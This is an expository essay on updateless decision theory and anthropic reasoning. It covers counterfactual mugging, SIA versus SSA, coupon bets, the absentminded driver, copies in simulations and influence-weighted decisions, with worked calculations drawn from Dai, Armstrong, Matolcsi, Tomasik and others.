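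Part of this dispute is about whether we are judging the choice of a policy or the agent's later decision. Designers who write a program before it has observed anything are choosing a policy, and they have good reason to choose one that pays Omega. An agent that has already seen the coin land heads still needs a reason to do what its designers would have wanted.

It would have one if it cared about the tails world. When a commenter on a later post of Dai's said they cared only about the actual world, Dai replied that people who expect to meet Omega should want their future selves to care about other worlds too. The weights in UDT behave more like caring than like belief. An agent that has seen heads has no doubt about how the coin landed, yet it still gives the tails world half the weight. As a belief about the coin, 1/2 would now be absurd, but someone can care about two worlds equally even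 after learning which one they are in. When asked whether the weights were just probabilities under another name, cousin_it asked what they would be probabilities of. A sorting algorithm sorting the list (1, 3, 2) is in every universe that runs it on that list, and there is no further fact about which one it is "really" in.

### From anthropics to ethics

Dai developed UDT partly in response to anthropic problems, which are puzzles about observers and their locations. Dai's *Torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher* applies UDT to a thought experiment that Bostrom used against the self-indication assumption (SIA). Physicists have two theories they consider equally likely, and there are a trillion times as many observers if the second is true. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because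 by SIA the second theory is already a trillion times more probable than the first.

Dai adds some consequences. The experiment costs a dollar. If the physicists skip it and assume the second theory, they will build a power plant that works if they are right and explodes and kills someone if they are wrong. Under UDT, the two theories keep their equal weights, and the physicists do not treat their own existence as evidence. But for each time that someone makes this decision in the small world, people make it a trillion times in the large one. If a dollar is worth d and a death is as bad as k, skipping the experiment changes the value of the policy by

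1/2 × (d − k) + 1/2 × 10¹² × d

The physicists should skip the experiment if saving a dollar for each of about a trillion people is worth one death. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's well-known puzzle about whether one person's torture is worse than a vast number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. The philosopher's confidence about physics has become a view about whether many tiny benefits can outweigh one terrible harm. Dai concludes that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". One commenter was tempted to measure value in each universe as a fraction of its observers. This would cancel the factor of a trillion, and the physicists would do the experiment unless a dollar was worth half a death.

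Dai hoped the link would let intuitions about one subject inform the other, and has argued that we should discount people's interests by a measure of complexity. Some readers distrusted the link because a strong but mistaken intuition about ethics could now spread to questions about physics. Another reader thought UDT corrected some errors in older theories but left all the real questions to an unspecified "preference".

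The reader of Armstrong's post who thought that repeated copying must produce definite frequencies found it ironic that Dai had invented UDT to understand anthropic reasoning, because in that reader's view UDT mostly avoided the problem. A UDT agent can decide how to bet in every round of a copying experiment, but it uses weights and values that someone chose beforehand, and the formula works equally well with any others. If there is a correct expectation to have, as the reader believed, UDT does not supply it.

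### Correlated copies and selfish agents

The formula also assumes that the agent can work out P(h | i, f), the effect of its policy on each world. This is straightforward if the same code runs in several places. But Dai also counts procedures that are written differently but always give the same answer, and even a procedure that returns only the first digit of the agent's answer. Fixing what the agent does also fixes something about what each of these correlated copies does. Suppose the people simulating the dam program save money by running a crude imitation that matches it on 99 inputs out of 100. The program then has to estimate how likely the imitation is to make the same choice. Dai assigns this work to a "mathematical intuition" module and describes how to build one as an open problem. Humans have a harder time than programs because they cannot read their own source code or compare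 it with anyone else's.

Correlation causes particular trouble when agents with different goals meet. According to *SUDT*, which presents a simplified version of UDT, people only know how to use it to solve very symmetric games. For example, in a large population where 90% of agents use UDT and 10% use causal decision theory, random pairs might play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which theory the other player uses. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. The UDT agents choose for all of their kind at once. They average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 if they cooperate and 1 if they betray, so they cooperate. The causal agents betray everyone and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

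A causal agent in this population would have good reason not to become a UDT agent or hand its decisions over to one. This is awkward for UDT, because one of the main arguments for it is that other agents would want to adopt it. One response is that no rule can do best against every opponent. A sensible driver swerves to avoid a rock rolling down the middle of the road, so the rock "wins", but this is no reason for drivers to refuse to swerve. Dai was not satisfied with this sort of answer because causal agents, unlike rocks, have a decision theory.

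Selfishness is even harder to accommodate. UDT assigns fixed values to histories of the world as seen from outside, but a selfish person cares about "me", and each copy uses that word for a different person. Suppose Freya has two copies, one in a blue room and one in a green room. An experimenter will ask the copy in the blue room for $10 and, if she pays, will give $100 to the copy in the green room. Before they open their eyes, both copies like this arrangement, because each thinks she has an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $100, an average gain of $45. Once the copy in the blue room sees the walls, she no longer wants to pay. If told that she should have committed to paying a minute ago, she could reply that she didn't, and that the woman in the green room is now somebody else.

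Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* lists three ways to design a selfish agent. Its utility can depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical agent that tries to maximise a reward signal. It can have a fixed utility function that includes a detailed description of the agent, as in UDT. Or its utility function can change as it learns more. Under the second design, a description of Freya written before the experiment applies equally to both copies, so each will value the other's money as much as her own, and the copy in the blue room will pay. If a designer specified that only the money in the blue room matters, the copy in the green room would want the other copy to have the money, which isn't selfish either. The third design allows each copy to care about herself after she sees her room, but this brings back the disagreement between what she wants before and after she opens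 her eyes.

A UDT agent also never revises its initial weights, so its choices depend on them in a way that an updating agent's do not. In most situations this hardly matters, because the agent's policy already contains a suitable response to every piece of evidence. But an agent that meets Omega should pay only if it gave the tails world a starting weight above 1/101, or about 1%, even when it can clearly see that the coin landed heads. cousin_it mentions a prior that favours worlds with short programs as the most general choice, but notes that this prior varies with the programming language. UDT works with any prior, so where the weights should come from is a separate question.

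The agent still updates on the results of its own calculations, and an opponent can exploit this. Suppose two players each write down a demand for part of $10, and both get nothing if the demands total more than $10. A human playing a superintelligence can demand $9. The superintelligence will work out what the human has done, treat it as a fact and settle for $1. To avoid this, it would have to choose its policy before taking account of what it has calculated about the human, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to make an agent updateless about mathematical and logical facts. It is also unclear what happens when both players try to commit first.

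Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists most of these difficulties among seven open problems. UDT had once seemed to solve several old puzzles at once. Fourteen years after proposing it, Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven and was "really not sure" that UDT was even on the right track. The list includes Dai's own treatment of anthropic reasoning, which held that rival views about observers are really different preferences. This now seemed to Dai to sidestep the problem, at least until somebody explains where those preferences come from.

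## When betting odds match self-locating probabilities

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) uses a coupon example to show that changing only the values of an agent with no beliefs about its own location can switch it from betting like a follower of SIA to betting like a follower of SSA. We would expect this if rival views about observers are really different preferences, as Dai once held.

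A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person. If it lands tails, it creates two identical people in identical rooms. Everyone it creates can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most that they should pay? Identical people who get the same offer will make the same choice, so on tails the machine sells either two coupons or none. At a price of x, someone who adds up the gains of all the copies values a policy of buying at

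1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

and breaks even at x = 2/3. Someone who cares about the average gain per copy values the same policy at

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x

and breaks even at x = 1/2. An observer who took these prices for probabilities of tails would conclude that people who add follow SIA and that people who average follow SSA. In fact, both calculations use only the coin's own 1/2.

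Averaging even reproduces SSA's awkward dependence on the reference class, because the break-even price depends on whose welfare the buyer averages. Suppose the buyer averages over the copies and n bystanders, who exist however the coin lands and buy nothing. The break-even price becomes 2(n + 1)/(3n + 4), which is 1/2 with no bystanders and approaches 2/3 as their number grows. With ten bystanders it is 11/17, or about 65%. SSA gives Beauty exactly the same probability of tails if she includes ten ordinary mornings in her reference class.

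Selfish buyers can identify themselves with either their bodies or their minds. Suppose the machine can make two people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and is equally likely to make either one on heads. A Beauty who identifies herself with her body doesn't care what happens on heads if only Snow White exists. A Beauty who identifies herself with her mind regards whoever exists on heads as herself, because the two people are psychologically identical. On tails, each kind of Beauty cares only about her own coupon.

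| What the buyer cares about | Value of buying on heads | Value of buying on tails | Break-even price | Bets like a follower of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single cause, or everyone's total welfare | −x | 2(1 − x) | 2/3 | SIA |
| The copies' average welfare | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 | SSA |
| Herself, identified by her mind | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 | SSA |
| Herself, identified by her body | −x or 0, equally likely | 1 − x | 2/3 | SIA |

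Armstrong's argument for these prices begins with an agent who exists before the toss and can commit her later selves to a policy. The people in the machine have no earlier self, so he adds the principle that the origin of a decision problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices and consequences are the same. Selfish copies would not feel bound by a commitment that benefits someone else. For them, he assumes that agents should choose alike in any two situations where the same joint choices are possible and lead to the same payoffs. A causal decision theorist can object that this assumption already treats the copies' choices as one choice, which is the point in dispute.

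Anthropic decision theory extends the method to agents that are similar but not identical. Armstrong defines a "linking" as a restriction on the choices that two agents can make together, and a linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. "We will choose alike" is self-confirming for identical copies, but "we will choose differently" is not, because copies who believed it would still choose alike. An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. For example, if each copy has a 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p extra because it likes the colour, the copies can still count on choosing alike at any price below 66.7p or above 71.7p.

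### Two ways to reach the same price

None of these buyers has a belief about which room they are in. A buyer who does have one can arrive at the same price, provided that the belief goes with the right view of what a choice affects. Take a buyer who adds up the copies' gains. Under causal decision theory, she considers only the coupon in front of her. Under evidential decision theory, she reasons that if she buys, any other copy will buy too. Combining each theory with each probability of tails gives four calculations:

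Causal, with SIA: 2/3 × (1 − x) + 1/3 × (−x), which breaks even at 2/3

Evidential, with SSA: 1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x), which breaks even at 2/3

Causal, with SSA: 1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x), which breaks even at 1/2

Evidential, with SIA: 2/3 × 2(1 − x) + 1/3 × (−x), which breaks even at 4/5

The best policy for this buyer is to pay up to 2/3. An evidential buyer who uses SIA counts the extra copy both in her belief and in the consequences, so she will pay almost 80p. At that price, the copies lose nearly 20p per toss on average. A causal buyer who uses SSA doesn't count the extra copy in either, so she turns down coupons at 60p, although buying them would earn the copies an average of 10p per toss.

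The match between causal reasoning and SIA extends beyond the coupon case. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, proved a general version while studying an absentminded driver who sits in a bar planning his trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

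If he continues with probability p at each exit, he can expect

V(p) = 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Now he reaches an exit. If he follows his plan, he will see the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so over many trips 60% of the exits he sees will be first exits. If he takes 60% as his probability and reconsiders p for this exit and any later one, he will want to continue only a third of the time. He has learned nothing, since he knew he would reach an exit, yet he now prefers a plan that is worth just 1. The error resembles that of the buyer who pays 80p. He counts the second exit once as a place where he might be and again as part of the future of the first.

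Piccione and Rubinstein's remedy is to treat each visit to an exit as a separate self, who chooses only for that moment and takes the behaviour of the other selves as given. The driver's two exits then play the part of Beauty's two wakings, and a short calculation shows why the best plan survives. At the first exit, continuing is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4, or 4 − 3p, and exiting is worth 0. At the second, continuing is worth 3 less than exiting. He sees an average of 1 + p exits per trip, so his probabilities for the two are 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p), and his expected gain from continuing is

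1/(1 + p) × (4 − 3p) + p/(1 + p) × (−3) = (4 − 6p)/(1 + p)

The numerator, 4 − 6p, is the slope of V. At p = 2/3 it is zero, so the driver is indifferent between continuing and exiting and has no reason to abandon his plan. The general proof has the same structure. If an agent becomes slightly more likely to take an action, the value of its policy changes by the gain from that action at each decision point, multiplied by the expected number of times the agent gets there. SIA's probabilities are these expected numbers, rescaled to add up to 1. At the best policy no small change helps, so no single action looks better than following the policy.

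Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) restates the result for updateless agents (CDT is causal decision theory). In a memoryless environment, an agent passes through a series of states, receives an observation in each, and acts on that observation alone. The result requires that the expected number of steps is finite, that the agent can randomise afresh at each step, and that it values the final outcome in the same way wherever it is.

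Counterfactual mugging fits this description if Omega predicts the agent by simulating it. An agent that sees heads might be in the real heads world, or it might be Omega's simulation in the tails world. Under SIA these are equally likely. Paying costs $100 in the heads world and brings in $10,000 in the tails world, so the expected gain is 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950. A UDT agent, which compares the two policies without updating, finds the same advantage. The agent that updates also pays, as long as it doesn't treat seeing heads as proof that the coin landed heads.

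Caspar Oesterheld gave the parallel argument for evidential decision theory in a comment on Taylor's post. His argument uses the version of SSA that counts only observers with exactly the same evidence, also known as double halving. If a world has probability P and contains k copies with the agent's evidence, the agent assigns probability P/k to being each of them. It also assumes that all k will act as it does, so it evaluates the same joint choice k times, each with weight P/k. These weights sum to P, so the number of copies cancels out, leaving the ordinary value of a policy. This argument needs a condition too, namely that copies who observe something different keep to the existing policy.

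Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, compare the two pairings. The best policy is an equilibrium under both, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to deviate. Their examples also show why the agent may need to randomise. A company might install a content-recommending program on many phones and have no contact with it for a day. If every copy showed its user the same thing, the company would learn very little, so each copy should choose at random.

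### Settling for a bad policy

The best policy is always an equilibrium, but other policies can be equilibria too. In the original driver's problem, V has a single peak, so the best policy is the only equilibrium. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025), which sets out a new formal framework for such problems, likewise finds that the driver's only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3.

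Suppose, however, that the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. The driver should never exit. But if he expects himself always to exit, he will be certain that he is at the first exit. If he continued once, he would leave at the next exit and get 0 instead of 1, so he exits. The value of continuing with probability p is now 1 − p + 2p², which is lowest at p = 1/4. The slope is also zero there, so a causal driver who expects to continue a quarter of the time sees no reason to change, even though his policy is the worst available.

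An evidential driver with double-halving beliefs avoids both traps because he considers what will happen if he acts the same way at each exit. According to *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), the equilibria for this kind of agent are exactly the best policies when all its decision points look alike. When they look different, the agent can also settle on a suboptimal policy. For example, suppose two copies, numbered 1 and 2, receive $10 if both press A, $1 if both press B, and nothing otherwise. If each expects the other to press B, each will press B. A UDT agent compares policies that specify an action for each copy, so it chooses A for both.

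That is UDT's advantage over agents that reason from where they are, but it can be hard to put into practice. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when every decision point looks the same and the agent makes only a few decisions, so no known method solves all such problems quickly. The equilibria of causal agents who use SIA are easier to look for, because they are the points where a search by small improvements stops.

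*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* compares methods on 61 test problems, some of them about agents tested in simulation. A commercial solver designed to guarantee the best answer finished only on tiny problems, while methods that look only for an equilibrium could handle much larger ones. The most successful were forms of regret matching, which makes an action more likely the more the agent would have gained by taking it earlier. They were often orders of magnitude faster than ordinary gradient methods, and their policies were at least as good. An agent that tried to follow UDT in a large problem might well have to use a method that looks only for an equilibrium, and it would then have no guarantee of doing better than a causal agent with SIA beliefs.

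### Predictors that are not copies

In the cases so far, only exact copies of the agent have depended on its choice, and the agent might be any of them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether self-locating beliefs can still justify the ex ante optimal policy when the dependence is looser. For example, twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma might think alike but wear shoes of different colours. Each can tell from her shoes which twin she is, so ordinary self-locating beliefs give her no reason to cooperate, even though her choice is still evidence about her sister's.

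They begin with Newcomb's problem, which is like the case of the two transparent boxes except that the agent cannot see into the one that may hold $1 million. Causal decision theory normally recommends taking both boxes, since the prediction has already been made. But if the agent thinks it has an even chance of being the predictor's simulation, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

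A predictor that is right 75% of the time behaves like one that tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and runs a simulation on tails. There are then 1.5 runs of the agent on average, one of them real, so SIA assigns a probability of 1/3 to being simulated. The expected gain from taking one box over taking both is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Multiplying this by the 1.5 runs gives $499,000, which equals the difference between the values of the two policies before the prediction ($750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both).

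The method also works in stranger cases. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, because a drug stops her from remembering her decisions, and a single betrayal is enough to incriminate Dorothea. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave the same way if, for each decision, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority five times out of six. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations of her and one real Dorothea, and assign a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. She then has three equilibria: never cooperating, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. Cooperating 88% of the time is the best policy, with an expected payoff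 of about 2.19, compared with 2.08 for never cooperating. Cooperating 36% of the time is the worst of all policies, with an expected payoff of about 1.68.

Some kinds of dependence don't match any fixed number of simulations. For these, Cooper and colleagues weight each place where the agent might be by the expected number of times it occurs, multiplied by how strongly the behaviour there responds to a small change in the agent's policy. With these weights, the best policy is again an equilibrium for a causal agent, as long as the dependence is smooth and everything that depends on the agent randomises independently each time. The dependence can also jump suddenly, as when a predictor fills the box only if the agent's chance of taking one box is at least 90%. Cooper and colleagues prove that when jumps are allowed, there is a problem whose best policy no reasonable self-locating beliefs can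 justify to a causal agent. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being somewhere that cannot occur.

These weights look less and less like beliefs. Infinitely many sets of weights support the same policy, and Dorothea need not have any evidence that Theodora is simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as it does, including a prediction in somebody else's mind. But they also say explicitly that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, which is an unusual reason to believe something.

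### Betting for two and expecting for one

One could instead try to infer the correct beliefs from good policies. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer describes the natural way to do this, which is to turn Beauty's situation into a decision problem, work out what each candidate belief would make her do, and ask whether those actions look reasonable. Dutch book arguments are a special case in which one tries to show that someone with the wrong beliefs will accept bets that are sure to lose money overall.

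Armstrong thinks such arguments cannot decide between SIA and SSA, because they rely on an unstated assumption about how much the copies value each other. He also thinks the usual appeal to accuracy fails. Someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but this could mean half of the wakings or half of the tosses. Counting wakings favours 1/3 and counting tosses favours 1/2, and the experiment does not determine which Beauty should count.

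The chocolate bet in Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* makes the difficulty more precise. Beauty's "probability" of heads, the p at which she is indifferent between betting on the coin and betting on the random number, varies smoothly with her view of repeated pleasures. Let s be the value to her of the second, forgotten chocolate as a fraction of the first one's value. On tails, the random number gives her one chocolate with probability 2p(1 − p) and two with probability p², so the options are equally good when

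1/2 = 1/2 × p + 1/2 × [2p(1 − p) + (1 + s)p²]

This simplifies to (1 − s)p² − 3p + 1 = 0. Setting s = 1 gives the earlier answer of 1/3, and setting s = 0 gives (3 − √5)/2, the earlier answer of about 0.382. If the second chocolate is worth half as much as the first, p = 3 − √7, or about 0.354.

Even the upper figure assumes that the experimenters draw a new random number at each waking, which gives Beauty two chances of a chocolate if the coin lands tails. If they used the same number both times, a Beauty who saw no value in repetition would get her chocolate with probability p however the coin landed, and her "probability" of heads would be 1/2. But the rule for drawing random numbers seems irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads.

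Matolcsi suggests using a happy planet that appears far away as the prize, because money is worth more in some worlds than in others (ten dollars won during hyperinflation won't buy much). He thinks this brings Sleeping Beauty's answer back to 1/3. But it doesn't work for the question "Am I in a simulation?", because the planet would have to appear either inside the simulation or outside it. He still finds probability a useful abstraction for everyday matters such as rain.

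One could also conclude that bets are the wrong way to define belief. A reader of Matolcsi's essay objected that winning hypothetical bets and measuring how likely something is seem to be different ideas, even when they give the same number. Joe Carlsmith, whose case for SIA Matolcsi finds sympathetic, argues at greater length for keeping them separate. A Beauty who gives heads a probability of 1/2 and cares about her other waking will insist on two-to-one odds before betting on heads, because on tails she would lose twice. She can refuse an even bet because of that second loss and still expect heads as much as tails when she leaves the room.

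Carlsmith considers the reply that she is also forming her expectations on behalf of two people. If the coin lands tails, each copy will feel the small shock of being wrong, and surely she cares about that too. He grants that this reply may have some merit. But it only explains why she might want to be less confident of heads, without showing that heads is less likely. A nervous person might want to expect bad news in much the same way.

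He also thinks that people who ask whether the universe contains a vast number of copies of them usually want to know what exists, and that they often need some answer before they can decide how to bet. As he puts it, whether a dog exists is a different question from whether you love it. This makes him suspicious of adjusting beliefs to produce the right actions. Someone who faces two transparent boxes and thinks it wise to leave the $1,000 behind can do so without first coming to believe that they might be a simulation.

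In *The tyranny of the objective*, Schwarz supports the idea that self-locating beliefs are governed by evidence, though he does not mention bets. He holds that all ordinary belief is about how things are from our own position. We learn that it is raining here and now, and only infer from this that it rains somewhere in the history of the world. Beliefs about location would then need no special rules, and Beauty's opinion about the day would be of the same kind as her opinion about the weather. Schwarz admits that this does not by itself solve the difficult puzzles about observers.

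In the coupon case, a causal buyer who gives tails a probability of 2/3 and an evidential buyer who gives it 1/2 will accept and refuse the same offers. Matolcsi thinks this leaves nothing to settle between them. Carlsmith can say that at least one of them is wrong about the coin, but he has to show this without appealing to how much money they make.

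## Weighting copies by what their choices affect

In the coupon examples, every copy had the same amount to win or lose, but copies often have different amounts at stake. The dam program's real run determines whether a town floods, while each simulated run affects only a few seconds of simulation. That difference matters far more than whether the probability of tails is 1/2 or 2/3. Several writers on UDT therefore think an agent should weight its copies by what their choices affect.

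Each copy's act has consequences of its own, and correlated copies choose alike, so the agent adds up the consequences at every location where one of them acts. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σ m(c) × u(a, c)

where the sum runs over all the locations c, m(c) is the measure of a location, and u(a, c) is the value of what the act brings about through the copy there. In a choice between two acts, the stakes s(c) are the size of the difference between their values at c. A location's influence share is the fraction of the total effect that runs through it:

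share(c) = m(c) × s(c) / (the sum of m × s over all locations)

Suppose that one copy is in base reality, a world that is not itself a simulation, and has stakes of 10¹². A million other copies are in simulations and have stakes of 1 each. If all of them have the same measure, the base copy has only about a millionth of the experiences, but its influence share is

10¹² / (10¹² + 10⁶) ≈ 0.999999

or 99.9999%. When there are only two options, a location with more than half of the influence settles the choice, because the others could not outweigh it even if they all favoured the other option. This agent should act as if the base copy were the only one. It would take about a trillion simulations, rather than a million, to change that.

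The share of influence depends on the choice as well as on the copy. If the same agent is deciding whether to hum a tune that every copy would enjoy equally, the stakes are 1 for every copy, and the simulated copies have 99.9999% of the influence.

Influence shares make sense only when the effects of separate copies add up, and sometimes they don't. Suppose three copies vote on whether to open the floodgates, and the majority decides. If all three vote the same way, changing any single vote would make no difference, so each copy's stakes are zero, even though the three votes together determine the outcome. The general UDT formula can handle this case because it assigns values to whole histories.

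### Counting the stakes twice

The sum V already includes the stakes, so an agent that treated its influence shares as probabilities and then calculated expected utility in the usual way would count the stakes twice. An influence share of 99.9999% is therefore not a probability, and an agent can act as if it were in base reality without believing it is there.

Take a woman with two copies of equal weight, both of whom spend their money on meals for hungry people. A dollar buys ten meals where the first copy lives and one meal where the second lives. Someone offers both copies a bet that wins $1 at the first location and loses $20 at the second. The correct calculation is

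1/2 × 10 × 1 − 1/2 × 1 × 20 = 5 − 10 = −5

so they should refuse. The bet would provide ten meals in one place at the cost of twenty in the other. The influence shares for a dollar are 10/11 and 1/11. If the copies use these as probabilities and multiply by the value of a dollar again, they get

10/11 × 10 × 1 − 1/11 × 1 × 20 = 80/11 ≈ 7.3

and accept.

They could safely use the shares as weights if they counted dollars instead of meals. The result would be 10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 20 = −10/11, and they would refuse again. As with the two designers of the dam program, the factor of ten can go into the weights or the values, but not both. The coupon buyer who paid almost 80p made a similar mistake with the number of copies.

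Dollar bets reveal the shares, not the underlying weights. *Probabilities are not the right concept* mentions a donor to AI safety who wonders whether there are alien civilisations within reach. Without aliens, humanity could get more of the universe, so a dollar that helps humanity survive does more good. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 50% chance of aliens, but that a dollar does four times as much good without them. She will risk up to $4 to win $1 on a bet that there are none, as if she thought this 80% likely. If a charity used the 80% figure and also adjusted for how much more good a dollar does without aliens, it would count that difference twice.

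An agent with little time to think could still find a number like the influence share useful. One LessWrong commenter suggested deciding which situations to plan for in advance by comparing how much control the agent would have in each.

### Probably simulated, but betting otherwise

In 2010 Wei Dai applied this view to ancestor simulations, which a later civilisation runs of its own past. Dai advised readers to regard themselves as all of their copies, simulated and real, and to decide for all of them together, rather than assign probabilities to being in a simulation. Someone who thinks that the real copy's decisions have the most important and far-reaching consequences will then act mostly as if that copy were the only one. Dai made this conditional on the reader's preferences, because the reader's values determine which consequences are important.

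Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, follows much the same policy, although he is willing to say that he is probably in a simulation. (Most of the essay is about how simulators might manipulate an AI that makes predictions.) He expects advanced civilisations to be curious about how people think just before their species develops its most powerful technology. They could find out with few resources by running solipsist simulations, each containing one mind and whatever it perceives. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he adds that the simulated minds would vastly outweigh the real ones even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that a spacefaring civilisation uses a billionth of its resources to simulate this period.

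People on an ordinary Earth spend hardly any time thinking about simulations, but simulators may be especially interested in the moments when they do. So while Matolcsi is alone at his desk writing about simulations, his best guess is that he is in a solipsist simulation that branched off from a larger one. If he were on a beach, he would put the chance of that below half. He imagines that when he finishes writing, the simulators will shut down most of the branches and merge one, picked at random, back into the larger simulation. He thinks there is a decent chance that he will first see a message in the sky thanking him for his work.

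But he would not take a $100 bet that the message will appear. If he is in a branch that is about to end, the winnings are worthless. In a small simulation made for fun, money can affect only the game. In a full simulation of Earth it can relieve real suffering, and in base reality it can help humanity survive and control vast resources. He would refuse the bet even if he thought the message 90% likely, because he could use the money only if the message didn't appear, in which case he would lose the bet.

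Matolcsi treats every decision as a kind of bet, including decisions about how to feel. Gazing dramatically at the sky would give a little satisfaction to the versions of him that are about to end, but it would waste the time of the version that continues. His probabilities change from minute to minute depending on what he is doing, while his policy stays the same.

This policy requires the copy in base reality to have more influence than all the simulated copies combined, and there might be extremely many simulations. Matolcsi answers that base realities are, taken together, much bigger than simulated ones. Simulations run on computers in some outer world, so they can't use more resources than that world has. If a civilisation spends a tenth of its resources on simulating its own critical period, the people in all those simulations together control at most a tenth of what depended on the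 original decisions. Running more simulations doesn't raise this limit, because each one must then be smaller or shorter. The argument assumes that decisions inside a simulation have no important effects outside it.

In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Matolcsi was still using the language of probability when he spoke of his best guess about where he was. Ngo suggested that there is no fact about "where you are", and that an agent is in many places at once. Each of its actions is then an enormous number of actions, most of which lead to nothing while a few have lasting effects. In his view, the many parts of the agent's mind negotiate how much it cares about each of these effects relative to the others.

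Matolcsi agreed that the question "where are you?" has no real answer, but thought one could still define which beings are similar enough to count as "you" and work out how they are distributed. He admitted it was unclear why anyone would want to know this. Ngo replied that similarity would not be enough, because Boltzmann brains can be identical to yours. The definition could exclude them only by mentioning their surroundings and what they can affect. Ngo proposed instead regarding the copies as a coalition, in which those with more impact are more central to who you are. An agent that thinks of itself this way has already counted the stakes in deciding how much of itself is in each place, so it shouldn't multiply by them again.

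The two of them would give the same advice about the choices Matolcsi describes. They disagree about whether the measure of worlds might be an objective fact, as Matolcsi considers possible, or something agents choose, the way they choose their ethics.

Matolcsi has also tried to put numbers on his own influence. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), he gives only 0.1% of his concern to worlds that run on simple mathematical laws. The rest goes to worlds that stand out in other ways, for example by being especially dramatic or beautiful. But the world he sees looks like one with simple laws. Objects all fall with the same acceleration, and there are no dragons to defy gravity. He can therefore affect the dramatic worlds only if some unlikely story is true, such as that a god in the most dramatic world created this orderly one and will eventually let its inhabitants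 out. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1% and then divides by four because they are so contrived. The share of his influence that runs through these other worlds is then

(0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25) / (0.999 × 0.001 × 0.25 + 0.001) ≈ 20%

Matolcsi lowers this to 10% because he seems to live at a crucial time in the history of an ordinary world, and to 1% because he has little idea what would help a dramatic world. The worlds with 0.1% of his concern therefore get about 99% of his influence. He says he more or less made up the numbers. Because of the remaining 1%, he thinks he should put a little more effort into becoming a better person, in case a strange god ever gives him power, and perhaps call his grandparents more often.

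### How simulations dilute the far future

The copy in base reality does not dominate every choice of this kind. Some altruists think almost all the good anyone can do lies in the very distant future, because a civilisation that spreads through space could create an enormous number of minds. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) asks how much simulations weaken this argument.

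One reply is that copies in short simulations don't weaken the case for working on the far future at all. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's advice that someone who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because a great deal depends on his actions if he is right. But this ignores that these copies, which have no distant future to affect, can still help those around them now. Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering. His example of short-term help is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there, and his example of a far-future project is spreading the idea that running detailed simulations of ecosystems is wrong because animals would suffer in them.

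Let E be the amount of experience on a planet like ours over the next century or two. Let N be the amount that an average civilisation about to colonise space will go on to create with its computers, and let F be the fraction of N that consists of simulations of whole planets at our stage of history. For each real planet, the simulated ones then contain F × N of experience between them. Tomasik's comparison simplifies to

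value of far-future work / value of short-term work = (N × T × D) / (E + F × N)

Only the copy on the real planet can affect the far future, so N appears once in the numerator. Every copy can help in the short term, so the denominator adds the real planet to all the simulated ones. T allows for the possibility that future digital minds will have more intense experiences than ours and be easier to help. D is a discount for how hard it is to do good so far ahead.

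Tomasik estimates D at 10⁻³. He might be 75% confident that some action will reduce the number of wild animals in the short term, but only about 53% confident that trying to improve the distant future will do more good than harm. The margin of success over failure falls from 50 percentage points to 6, which he rounds to a factor of ten. He adds a factor of a hundred because later generations, or the AI systems they build, may have other values and undo the work. He sets T at 10⁴, which would be right if 0.01% of future experience were a hundred million times as intense as ours. He sets F at 10⁻⁶, assuming that 0.01% of future experience will be in simulations of the past and that 1% of these will cover our period.

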